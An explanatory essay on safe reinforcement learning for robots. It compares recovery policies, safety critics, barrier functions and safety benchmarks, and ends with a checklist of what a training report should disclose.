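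1. Before training, the team stages violations and records them. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from these recordings.
2. At each step of training, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
3. If the risk is no higher than a threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. The software stores the result twice. The copy for the critic and the recovery policy contains the action the robot took. The copy for the task policy contains the action it proposed, even if the robot never took it.
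5. All three networks go on learning from the new data.

The team used crude methods to stage the accidents. For most of the tasks, they put the robot in a random position and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, an arm had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any of them. For this task, a simple controller moved the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. The recordings didn't have to show the robot succeeding, so recordings of accidents from other jobs would also work.

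The critic learns with the update from the previous section. On a physical robot, the team used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, so a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.0503, just enough to trigger a takeover. In the simulated mazes, raising the discount too far spread high risk estimates over so much of the map that the critic barely distinguished safe places from unsafe ones.

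Bharadhwaj and colleagues' learner instead draws other actions from the same policy, which works as long as the policy can produce a safe one. If a cart has learned to hurry, its policy may keep producing actions that drive it onward. A separate policy trained only to get out of trouble is then more useful.

### Why the task policy's data contains an action the robot never took

Suppose the delivery cart is heading for a person and its task policy proposes driving on. The recovery policy takes over, brakes and backs up a metre, and the cart earns no reward. If the task policy's data records that the cart braked, ended up a metre back and earned no reward, the task policy learns about braking but not about driving on. Its value estimate for driving on stays as high as before, so it will propose driving on again the next time the cart approaches a person.

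When the entry is relabelled as "drove on, ended up a metre back, no reward", the estimate for driving on falls. The entry is physically false, but it accurately describes the task policy's world, where every dangerous proposal turns into a retreat, and an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best behaviour in that world. The critic, however, must be trained on the true version. If its data recorded driving at a person as ending in a safe retreat, it would learn that driving at people is safe.

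When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the relabelling, the robot hardly ever succeeded in the block task. Training without the staged violations also made the results much worse. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after they had trained on the staged data worsened the results far less. Most of the protection in this task therefore came from failures recorded before training began.

The method needed few examples of violations. The full data set for the block task had 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained a violation. The method still performed well with 1,000 steps and got significantly worse only below that. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18, few enough for one person to stage by hand. A critic for a busy corridor would presumably need more examples, because a block can topple in only a limited number of ways.

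### A test on a surgical robot

The hardware test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Its arms are expensive and delicate, and the cables that drive them make its movements imprecise. Using only an overhead camera image, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching the red plastic obstacles in between. The team had recorded 6,000 steps beforehand, 649 of which contained a collision.

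They trained the robot three times with Recovery RL, three times without protection and three times with a constrained method that adjusts a multiplier on risk. Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer collisions than the other two. Thananjeyan and colleagues sum this up in one number,

score = (successes + 1) ÷ (violations + 1),

and by that measure Recovery RL did about three times as well as the next best method. In simulation it did 2 to 20 times as well. The score suits a robot that bumps into plastic. It would be a poor guide for anything worse, because 99 successes with nine violations earn the same score as nine successes with none.

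The team also checked which policy was in control when the remaining violations happened. On the surgical robot it was always the task policy, which means the critic had raised no alarm. In the simulated block task it was the recovery policy more than 95% of the time, so the critic had flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't get the arm out. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that an alarm is still useful when the recovery policy is weak, because it can alert a person.

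In the block tasks, a recovery policy that learned a model of the physics and used it to plan several steps ahead did far better than one that only reacted to the current state. The team suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

### Turning back while there is still a way back

Three years earlier, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues tried to protect a learner without using any recorded violations in *Leave no Trace* (2017). Like the reset-free learners described earlier, their robot has a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that learns to return everything to the starting position. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the reset policy's value estimate is roughly the chance that the robot can still return to the starting position.

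Before the robot takes an action from the forward policy, the software checks this estimate. If it is too low, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. For instance, an arm pushing a puck around a table should turn back before the puck reaches the edge, because it could not retrieve the puck from the floor. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, so the forward policy may explore further. A person has to step in only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

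All the tests were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. The puck-pushing arm needed half as many manual resets as an ordinary learner and ended up performing as well. A running robot on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many as an ordinary learner, and its final score was substantially higher.

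Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and has needed a manual reset. These failures happen during training, whereas in Recovery RL they happen before training, under supervision. Eysenbach's method also counts all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block that has slid out of reach.

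The robot's ability to get back to where it started is also a rough test of safety. The delivery cart could hit someone and still roll back to its dock. An arm that pours drinks would fail the test just by doing its job, because it can't put the drink back in the bottle. The test works best for dangers that leave the robot or its materials stranded, and it does little to detect injuries.

### Stepping in when the critic lacks data

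The surgical robot collided because its critic had not flagged the danger. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tries to prevent such collisions by stepping in when data is lacking, as well as when the predicted risk is high. Seo and colleagues' UNISafe does the same, but for a policy that has finished learning, and it has to run several networks. SEVI estimates both risk and uncertainty in one pass through its critic, which takes under 3 milliseconds on the real robot.

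For each state and action, the critic produces four numbers. One gives the best estimate of the risk, and the other three describe how much data supports it:

uncertainty = spread ÷ (evidence × (shape − 1)).

Suppose the spread is 1 and the shape is 3. With an evidence value of 5, the uncertainty is 1 ÷ (5 × (3 − 1)) = 0.1. With an evidence value of 1, it is 0.5. The network learns to output the evidence value, which is not a direct count. Training penalises the network for giving a high evidence value to an estimate that turns out to be wrong.

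The real task was to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a computer's motherboard. On this task, the recovery policy takes over if

estimated risk ≥ 0.65 or uncertainty ≥ 0.45.

An action with an estimated risk of 0.2 passes if the uncertainty is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. To check that the uncertainty depends on the amount of data, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck between two neighbouring ports. On 50 new recordings of the same mishap, the uncertainty was lower when the critic had been trained on more examples.

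### Three hours with a USB plug

This experiment is the best hardware evidence that stepping in helps during training. A Franka arm took ten actions a second and had up to 12 seconds per attempt. An unsafe event occurred when the arm entered a forbidden zone on the motherboard or pressed too hard. The team trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions, counted the unsafe events in each, and tested each final policy on 50 insertions. The table gives the averages.

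| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, without protection | 56 | 71% |
| SAC, without protection | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an ordinary risk critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, stepping in on risk alone | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, stepping in on risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

SEVI builds on SERL, the system for learning on real hardware mentioned earlier. The penalty method extends SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm. The penalty cut unsafe events by about a quarter and the ordinary risk critic cut them by 38%, each compared with the learner it started from.

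The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether uncertainty could trigger a takeover. Adding this trigger more than halved the unsafe events and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. Without it, SEVI did about as well as the ordinary critic or the penalty. Three sessions per method are too few to rank those three, whose averages are within five events of each other, but the gap between them and the full system is much wider than the variation between sessions.

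The benefit was smaller in simulation. The full system had 30% fewer unsafe events than an ordinary risk critic when pulling a block out of a stack and 13% fewer when fitting a nut onto a peg, compared with 57% fewer in the real task with the USB plug. That task may have suited the method better.

SEVI also needed a lot of data before its first session. An operator recorded 200 recoveries by remote control, each starting close to a failure and ending somewhere safe. The recovery policy learned only from these recordings, because exploring near a failure could have damaged the equipment. The task policy started from 50 successful demonstrations. Shithil and Liu used another 50 successful attempts and 50 failures to set the two thresholds. The critic learned from a separate set of recorded failures.

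The 50 staged failures used to set the thresholds alone outnumber the 41 unsafe events that SEVI avoided in an average session, compared with SERL. Staging them still makes sense if they are gentler than accidental failures, or if the same critic protects the robot over many sessions. Letting the arm fail might be simpler for a single three-hour session with a cheap connector.

Fifteen events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. Shithil and Liu say their system can't guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. Early in training, control can also switch back and forth repeatedly between the task and recovery policies when the robot is close to failure. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the USB success rate by less than 5%, but Shithil and Liu don't report how it affected the number of unsafe events, which matters more for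 safety.

SEVI also differs from Recovery RL in storing the action the robot actually took. By the argument about the cart, its task policy should then keep proposing the same bad actions. But takeovers became rarer as the policy improved in the one session for which Shithil and Liu plot them. One possible reason is that the task policy also trains on successful demonstrations, which draw it towards safe actions whether or not it learns what its own bad proposals lead to. The two systems differ in too many other ways to tell how much Recovery RL's relabelling would add.

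### Learners that need their own data

Relabelling works for off-policy methods, but on-policy methods assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. If a recovery controller chose the actions for 200 of an attempt's 1,000 steps, an on-policy method treats those actions as the policy's own, which biases each update.

The usual statistical repair compares how likely the policy and the recovery controller each were to choose a given action, and weights the action accordingly. It breaks down if the recovery controller always gives the same answer in the same state, as many do, because then there is no spread of probabilities to compare. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the recovery steps out of the adjustment but keep their rewards in the total:

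policy update = total reward × sum, over the steps the policy controlled, of the change that makes its action more likely.

In the example, the sum covers 800 steps and the reward covers all 1,000. The team prove that this calculation is correct on average for the policy and the recovery controller working together. It therefore suits a robot that will keep its recovery controller after training, as the team assume.

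Their recovery controller takes over whenever the robot strays too far from a normal standing posture, and the permitted distance grows as training goes on. Compared with standard PPO in simulation, the method reduced falls by a factor of 255 for a two-legged runner, 43 for a four-legged robot and 21 for a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. Standard PPO has no recovery controller, so much of the reduction presumably came from having one at all. The benefit of the correction is clearer on the four-legged robot, where 8.7% of the takeovers still ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached the team's success threshold in all ten runs, while the five other methods they tested never reached it.

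Daneshmand and colleagues start from a recovery controller that already works. They present their method as a better way to calculate updates and don't claim that it is practical on hardware. A team with a real robot dog would first have to obtain a working recovery controller, perhaps by training it in simulation.

### Building the caution into the policy

A robot trained with a safety filter may always need one. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid that could operate without a filter. Humanoids have little computing power to spare, and their noisy sensors make it hard to give a filter the robot's exact position. The team also argue that a policy may never learn the safety rule itself if a filter always corrects its mistakes.

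Their method relies on a *control barrier function*, which is a safety margin combined with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink. The limit is

rate of change of the margin ≥ −*α* × margin,

where the designer chooses *α*. If the margin is the cart's distance to a person and *α* is 1 per second, the cart may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, 1 m/s from 1 m away and 0.5 m/s from half a metre away. If the policy proposes 2 m/s at half a metre, the filter substitutes the closest permitted speed, 0.5 m/s. In steps of 0.1 seconds, the cart can lose at most 10% of its remaining distance per step, so it gets closer and closer but never touches the person.

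The barrier starts to slow the cart 2 m away, much earlier than a filter based on the safety value would, and never requires more than 2 m/s² of braking, half of what the cart can manage. The margin qualifies as a control barrier function only if some available action satisfies the limit in every state. With *α* at 4 per second, the cart could keep its full speed until it was half a metre away, but it would have to brake at 8 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. The designer has to know the machine well enough to avoid setting a limit it can't meet.

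Training takes place in simulation, where the robot carries out the filtered action and an extra reward term encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction. After training, the team remove the filter. Without it, a real Unitree G1 walked around obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would make an ordinary policy fail.

The method needs no examples of failure, but the designer has to write the margin as a formula, which is hardly possible for an open bag of sweets, though it can be done for an obstacle at a known distance. The mathematical guarantee also holds only in simulation, for the filter applied to a simplified model of the robot's motion. Once the filter is removed, nothing checks the real robot's actions before it takes them.

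Tayal and Nambi also train a policy to work without a guard. ShieldVLA uses its safety critic to determine what the policy should learn from each state. If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training uses only the task reward. If not, training pushes the policy towards safer actions and leaves out the reward, which would still have an influence if unsafe actions were only penalised.

The table shows how often simulated robots reached their goal without a violation, over 200 attempts per task. SafeVLA is a constrained method with an adjustable multiplier. The filter in the third column uses a barrier function to correct a policy, but the policy doesn't learn from the corrections.

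| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | Filter on a fixed policy | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 30% | 34% | 38% | 54% |
| Household navigation | 45% | 59% | 24% | 68% |
| Household fetching | 15% | 34% | 18% | 49% |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 10% | 34% | 29% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi also tried using the same critic as an ordinary penalty for the wheeled robot. The robot reached its goal safely in 33% of attempts, compared with 54% when the two signals were separate, and its total safety cost was slightly higher, at 7.8 against 6.9. Separating the signals mainly helped the robot complete its task and made it only a little safer.

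ShieldVLA's critic changes what the policy learns from a dangerous action, but it does not stop the robot from carrying out that action during training. For now the method belongs in simulation, where all of its tests took place. Even in its best result, almost a third of attempts were either unsafe or unfinished, so a policy trained this way would still need a safeguard around people.

### Does protection deprive the robot of lessons?

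A robot that never fails may not learn exactly where failure begins. It may also come to depend on being rescued, or miss a good solution that lies close to danger. Some of the evidence supports this objection. Liu and colleagues' drawer-opening arm got worse under constant corrections, and the success rate was lower with Cui and colleagues' active filter. In ShieldVLA's household navigation task, the filter on a fixed policy kept the safety cost slightly below ShieldVLA's, but the robot reached its goal safely about half as often as with no safety training.

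Eysenbach and colleagues gave a grid-world robot five separate estimates of its chance of getting back. When it turned back as soon as the average or any single estimate fell below a high threshold, it stopped learning and failed to solve the task. It explored well only when it waited until all five had fallen below the threshold. In the more realistic simulations, the choice of rule made little difference.

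In the USB experiment, by contrast, the arm with the most effective protection ended with the highest success rate, 83% compared with 71% for the unprotected one. A robot that has jammed its plug, or is waiting for someone to free it, learns little about insertion. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly explain that their clifftop runner wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

Interruptions can also help a robot learn by making a task gradually harder. In another of their simulations, the reset policy had to insert a peg into a hole, and the forward policy had to pull it out. At first the software interrupted the forward policy almost immediately, so the reset policy practised from right beside the hole. As the reset policy improved, the interruptions came later and the peg started further away. A learner that practised only insertion, with the peg removed from the hole after every attempt,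 never solved the task.

Not every kind of protection raised the success rate, however. The two versions that stepped in on risk alone ended at 66% and 68%, slightly below the unprotected arm, though the difference is small enough to be chance. In both of Shithil and Liu's simulated tasks, by contrast, every version with a recovery policy beat the unprotected learners. On hardware, protection of moderate quality seems to make little difference to success, and what matters is which actions it blocks. A plug has to touch the socket before it can go in, so a critic that treats all contact as dangerous would prevent the robot from learning the task as well as from having accidents.

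The objection is strongest when the protected area can't grow. *Leave no Trace* and SafeExplorer both let the robot go further as its skills improve, but SEVI's critic learns before the session starts, so a harmless area missing from its data may stay closed to the robot throughout. The objection is also strong if someone plans to remove the guard after training. SEVI's results don't show whether the arm would stay safe with its guard switched off, and CBF-RL adds its extra reward term so that the policy can stay safe without a guard.

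The definition of a violation also matters a great deal. If the team labels crooked plugs as well as broken wrists, it will be using the critic to prevent both. Labeling only broken wrists and the forces that lead to them lets the arm keep missing the socket as often as it needs to learn.

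## Judging whether the robot is safe enough

A team that says it trained a robot safely may mean that the robot did little harm while learning, or that the finished policy does little harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. A team can crash thousands of simulated robots during training and still end up with a safe policy. It can also use a guard that prevents every violation during training, while the policy itself stays dangerous.

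Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events while the arm was learning to insert the USB plug, but their main results don't include how many test insertions were unsafe once training was finished. The training count can't be used to estimate that number, because the policy kept changing throughout each session.

The number of unsafe events also depends on the counting rule. Shithil and Liu count a continuous stretch of unsafe behaviour as one event, unless someone resets the robot and it fails again. If the arm grinds against the motherboard for five seconds, they report one event, while a team that counts every step would report 50. Both rules are reasonable, but a reader can't compare the two totals.

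### Success can hide violations

The success rate measures only how often the robot finishes the task. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 24 vision-language-action models on standard simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and recorded safety violations as well as successes. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot caused a contact force above 200 newtons, pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm, or tilted something it was carrying by more than 15°. The team dropped a limit when the task required breaking it, so the robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

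Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs but broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. The kitchen policy with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, came sixth out of nine on safety.

Dividing successes by violations, as Recovery RL did for its surgical robot, can also mislead. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and a weaker policy, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, each made 900 kitchen runs. The weaker policy had about 388 successes and 432 unsafe runs, a ratio of 0.90. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had about 737 successes and 449 unsafe runs, a ratio of 1.64. Its ratio is almost twice as high, although it had slightly more unsafe runs.

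None of these figures shows how serious the violations were. Fan and colleagues therefore also score the worst violation in each run. For contact force, the score is

severity = (peak force − 200) ÷ 200, with a maximum of 1.

A contact of 201 newtons gets a severity score of 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. In the kitchen, the policy with the fewest unsafe successes had the highest average severity. But the score is capped at 1, so 400 newtons and 4,000 newtons score the same, and a reader worried about disasters also needs to know the largest force in any run.

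Some violations are too brief for a person watching a video to notice. On the tabletop, excessive force typically lasted a single control step. Other violations may come from the task itself. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. Either the limit is too strict for that task or the task needs a different setup, and the benchmark doesn't show which.

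Results also vary when the same training is repeated. Fan and colleagues retrained one model on 607 pairs of successful attempts. The two attempts in each pair started from the same position, but one was safe and the other unsafe. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three repetitions of the training. The best repetition reached 94.5%, so reporting only that figure would have overstated the improvement by more than half.

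### A robot that does nothing looks safe

A robot can score well on the *raw safe rate*, the share of runs without a violation, by doing nothing. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated household tasks without first training them on those tasks. The models completed 0% to 1.8% of their runs, but 78% to 83% of the runs had no violations. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task.

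One task was to retrieve an item from a crowded table without dropping or toppling anything. The model π0.5, a predecessor of the one that learned to make espresso, had no violations in 165 runs. But it touched a relevant object in only 30 of them and never retrieved the item.

Peng and colleagues call a run *engaged* once the robot touches a relevant object, and they separate how often the robot acts from how safely it acts:

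violation rate = share of runs engaged × violation rate among engaged runs.

The table shows both parts before and after the team trained the models on demonstrations that were both successful and safe.

| Model | Runs engaged | Violations among engaged runs | Violations among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, before | 56% | 30% | 16.7% |
| π0, after | 96% | 25% | 23.8% |
| π0.5, before | 41% | 54% | 22.3% |
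| π0.5, after | 84% | 21% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33% | 51% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, after | 89% | 42% | 37.3% |

All three models became safer once engaged, but π0 and SmolVLA broke the rules more often overall because they acted much more. The rate of violations once engaged better shows which policy handles objects more carefully. Someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen also needs the overall rate, because it indicates how many things the robot will break.

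Peng and colleagues' main measure is the share of runs that are both successful and safe, which a robot can't raise by doing nothing or by rushing. The four models they trained scored between 7.5% and 29.8%. The trained versions of π0 and π0.5 had almost identical success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points.

These benchmarks cover spills, knocks and falls. Fan and colleagues' scenes contain no people. Peng and colleagues' software can measure irreversible violations separately, but they released no rules whose violations count as irreversible. Good scores on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a robot will avoid disasters, which are also much rarer than the failures in these tests.

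### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the delivery cart completes 50 test trips without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p* per trip, the chance of 50 clean trips is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟ⁵⁰ ≈ 0.058.

The collision-free test is therefore consistent with a true collision rate of up to 5.8%. A cart that hits something on one trip in 20 would pass the test about 8% of the time.

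For longer tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run has a violation, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. Meeting the limit of two disasters per million trials calculated earlier would take about 1.5 million clean runs. If each run lasts 12 seconds, the time limit in the USB experiment, 3,000 runs take ten hours and 1.5 million take 208 days of continuous testing.

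The same calculation applies to small tests that did find violations. In a hardware trial with a small robot arm, Fan and colleagues found that four of 26 successful runs were unsafe, or 15%. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 34%.

The formula assumes the runs are independent. Fifty trips along the same empty corridor are closer to one test repeated 50 times than to 50 independent tests, and they provide little evidence about how the robot would behave in a corridor full of people. The team must also report every series of tests. If it runs the cart that fails one trip in 20 through ten separate series of 50 trips, the chance that at least one series has no failures is about 55%.

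### When the count starts again

Clean runs are evidence only about the policy and setting that produced them. If the cart has a violation on trip 2,000 and the team retrains it to fix the fault, the 1,999 clean trips came from the old policy. The new policy may have lost an ability the old one had, as the Pong learner did when training continued, so its count of clean trips starts at zero.

A change in the surroundings can have the same effect. In one of Peng and colleagues' tasks, a robot running a trained π0 model had to put an object in a drawer without toppling anything. With the same policy, robot and safety rule, it broke the rule in 33 of 105 runs when the objects were in their usual places and in 55 of 105 when the team moved them to other spots within reach.

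Moving from simulation to hardware is a larger change. Peng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of policy, task and layout, running each 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real Franka arm. The success rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for violation rates was only 0.09, so a low rate in simulation was no guide to the rate on the real arm. Part of this mismatch may have arisen because the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and because a person judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones.

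It therefore makes sense to finish training and freeze the policy before starting the long test. A robot that keeps learning while it works never has a finished policy to test, so its safety has to depend on something that stays fixed, such as a speed limit or a physical barrier, which the team can test separately.

### When the alarm is wrong

A safety critic also needs to be tested on how well it detects unsafe attempts. Shithil and Liu tested theirs on recorded USB attempts with new objects in view and the cables rearranged. It flagged 57% of the unsafe attempts and classified 91% of the safe ones as safe.

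The practical meaning of those percentages depends on how common unsafe attempts are. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 attempts are unsafe.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe attempts | about 29 | about 21 | 50 |
| Safe attempts | about 86 | about 864 | 950 |

The detector misses about 21 unsafe attempts and raises about 86 false alarms, which make up three-quarters of all alarms. The absence of an alarm is only mildly reassuring, because about 2.4% of attempts without one are unsafe, compared with 5% of all attempts.

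As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only five attempts in 1,000 were unsafe, the same detector would catch about three of them and raise about 90 false alarms. A person checking each alarm would find a real problem about once in 30 checks and might well stop looking carefully.

A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in missed unsafe attempts, which are more dangerous than false alarms. With the familiar setup, the detector caught 82% of unsafe attempts and passed 86% of safe ones, an average of 84%. With the new objects and cables, the average fell 10 points to 74%, while the share of unsafe attempts the detector missed rose 25 points, from 18% to 43%.

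The detector also has to raise the alarm in time. Shithil and Liu report that it flagged unsafe USB attempts after 26% of the time limit on average, or about three seconds. They measure this from the start of the attempt, so it doesn't show how long the arm had left before the accident. For the cart, the useful figure would be the distance left when the alarm sounds, which has to be more than 0.7 m at full speed.

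### Measuring overcaution

A filter that blocks every action never misses a hazardous one, so a low miss rate means little unless the team also reports how many safe actions the filter blocks. Mootz and colleagues compared three latent safety filters, each set to miss about 2% of hazardous actions, those after which braking would not prevent a collision. Using the same miss rate makes the comparison fair, because any filter can block fewer safe actions by missing more hazardous ones.

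In the test, a planner steered a simulated ball through a small maze with a block at a random position. The filters differed in how their image-compression networks were trained.

| Image network | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Trained only to predict what happens next | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Trained on prediction and safety labels | 32% | 32% | 1% |
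| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The refusal rates come from recorded random actions, and the last two columns come from runs with the planner. In those runs, the separate network used a slightly more cautious classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.

The first two filters cut collisions the most, but they also stopped the ball short of its goal, without a collision, in more than 60% of the runs where the goal was reachable. The third filter prevented most collisions, and the ball still reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Which filter is best depends on how much harm a collision would do. A team would accept a 7% collision rate for a ball in a maze, but for a cart among people it would need a filter that stops the cart more often, or one that prevents more collisions without more stops.

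Lowering the permitted miss rate makes every filter refuse more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered it from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16% to 28% for the best filter and from 30% to 67% for the one trained only on prediction. A report that takes the miss rate from one setting and the refusal rate from another can make a filter look better than it is at either setting.

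### What a guarantee covers

A formal guarantee is a proof that the robot will stay within certain limits if certain assumptions hold. It covers only the model of the robot used in the proof, the limits the designer specified, and the sensing assumed in the proof.

The delivery cart's stopping distance of 0.7 m, for example, assumes that the brakes slow the cart by 4 m/s every second. On a wet floor where they slow it only half as quickly, the cart needs 1.2 m. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking is false on that floor. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect the person, which they may not do through a glass door, and it doesn't cover a heavy box sliding off the cart when it brakes.

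Mootz and colleagues' filters have a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues also used for UNISafe. The team set each filter's threshold so that, of 598 recorded hazards, only the ten that looked least dangerous would have passed. On average over repeated calibrations, a new hazard has at most a 2% chance of passing if it comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. The robot's braking must also work whenever the filter triggers it.

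The guarantee applies to hazards as a whole, so a filter can satisfy it and still have a serious weakness. The filter trained only on prediction could not tell where the block was. When Mootz and colleagues gave it 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other, it never told the two apart. It still met the overall target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A cart with the same weakness could pass its certification because it avoids walls well, while missing a much larger share of the hazards that involve people.

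The 2% also applies to each hazardous action, not to a whole trip or day. If the planner proposes 35 hazardous actions in a day and each has an independent 2% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that at least one does is about 51%. The proof also assumes the same mix of actions as in the recorded data, and the team calibrated the filters on random actions. They leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions the planner chooses.

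Stronger guarantees of this kind require more recorded hazards: at least 49 for a 2% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit. Recording that many is easy with a simulated ball, but a team working with a real cart would have to stage or simulate most of them, and the guarantee would then cover only real hazards that resemble those recorded.

### What a training report should disclose

A reader can check a claim of safe training only if the report includes the following.

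1. The exact definition of each violation, who or what recorded it, and whether a long violation counts once or at every step.
2. All violations during training, with hardware and simulation listed separately, and the number of times a person stepped in.
3. All violations incurred to collect safety data, including staged failures, calibration runs and side experiments. Shithil and Liu's count of unsafe events, for example, covers only the training sessions.
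4. Violations by the finished policy, with the number of runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence, and whether the guard was on or off.
5. How many runs were safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, and in how many the robot never engaged with the task.
6. The worst single event, in physical units such as newtons or metres per second, as well as any average severity.
7. Results from every training run and every test series, including the ones the team abandoned.
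8. Any change to the policy, the robot or its surroundings since the tests, and how many runs the team has made since then.
9. The detector's misses and false alarms at a realistic rate of danger, and how much time or distance remains when the alarm sounds.
10. The share of safe actions the filter refuses and the share of tasks left unfinished, at the same setting as the reported miss rate.
11. The assumptions behind any formal guarantee, and how the team checked each one on the actual machine.
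12. The disasters that the tests could not include, and what is supposed to prevent each of them.
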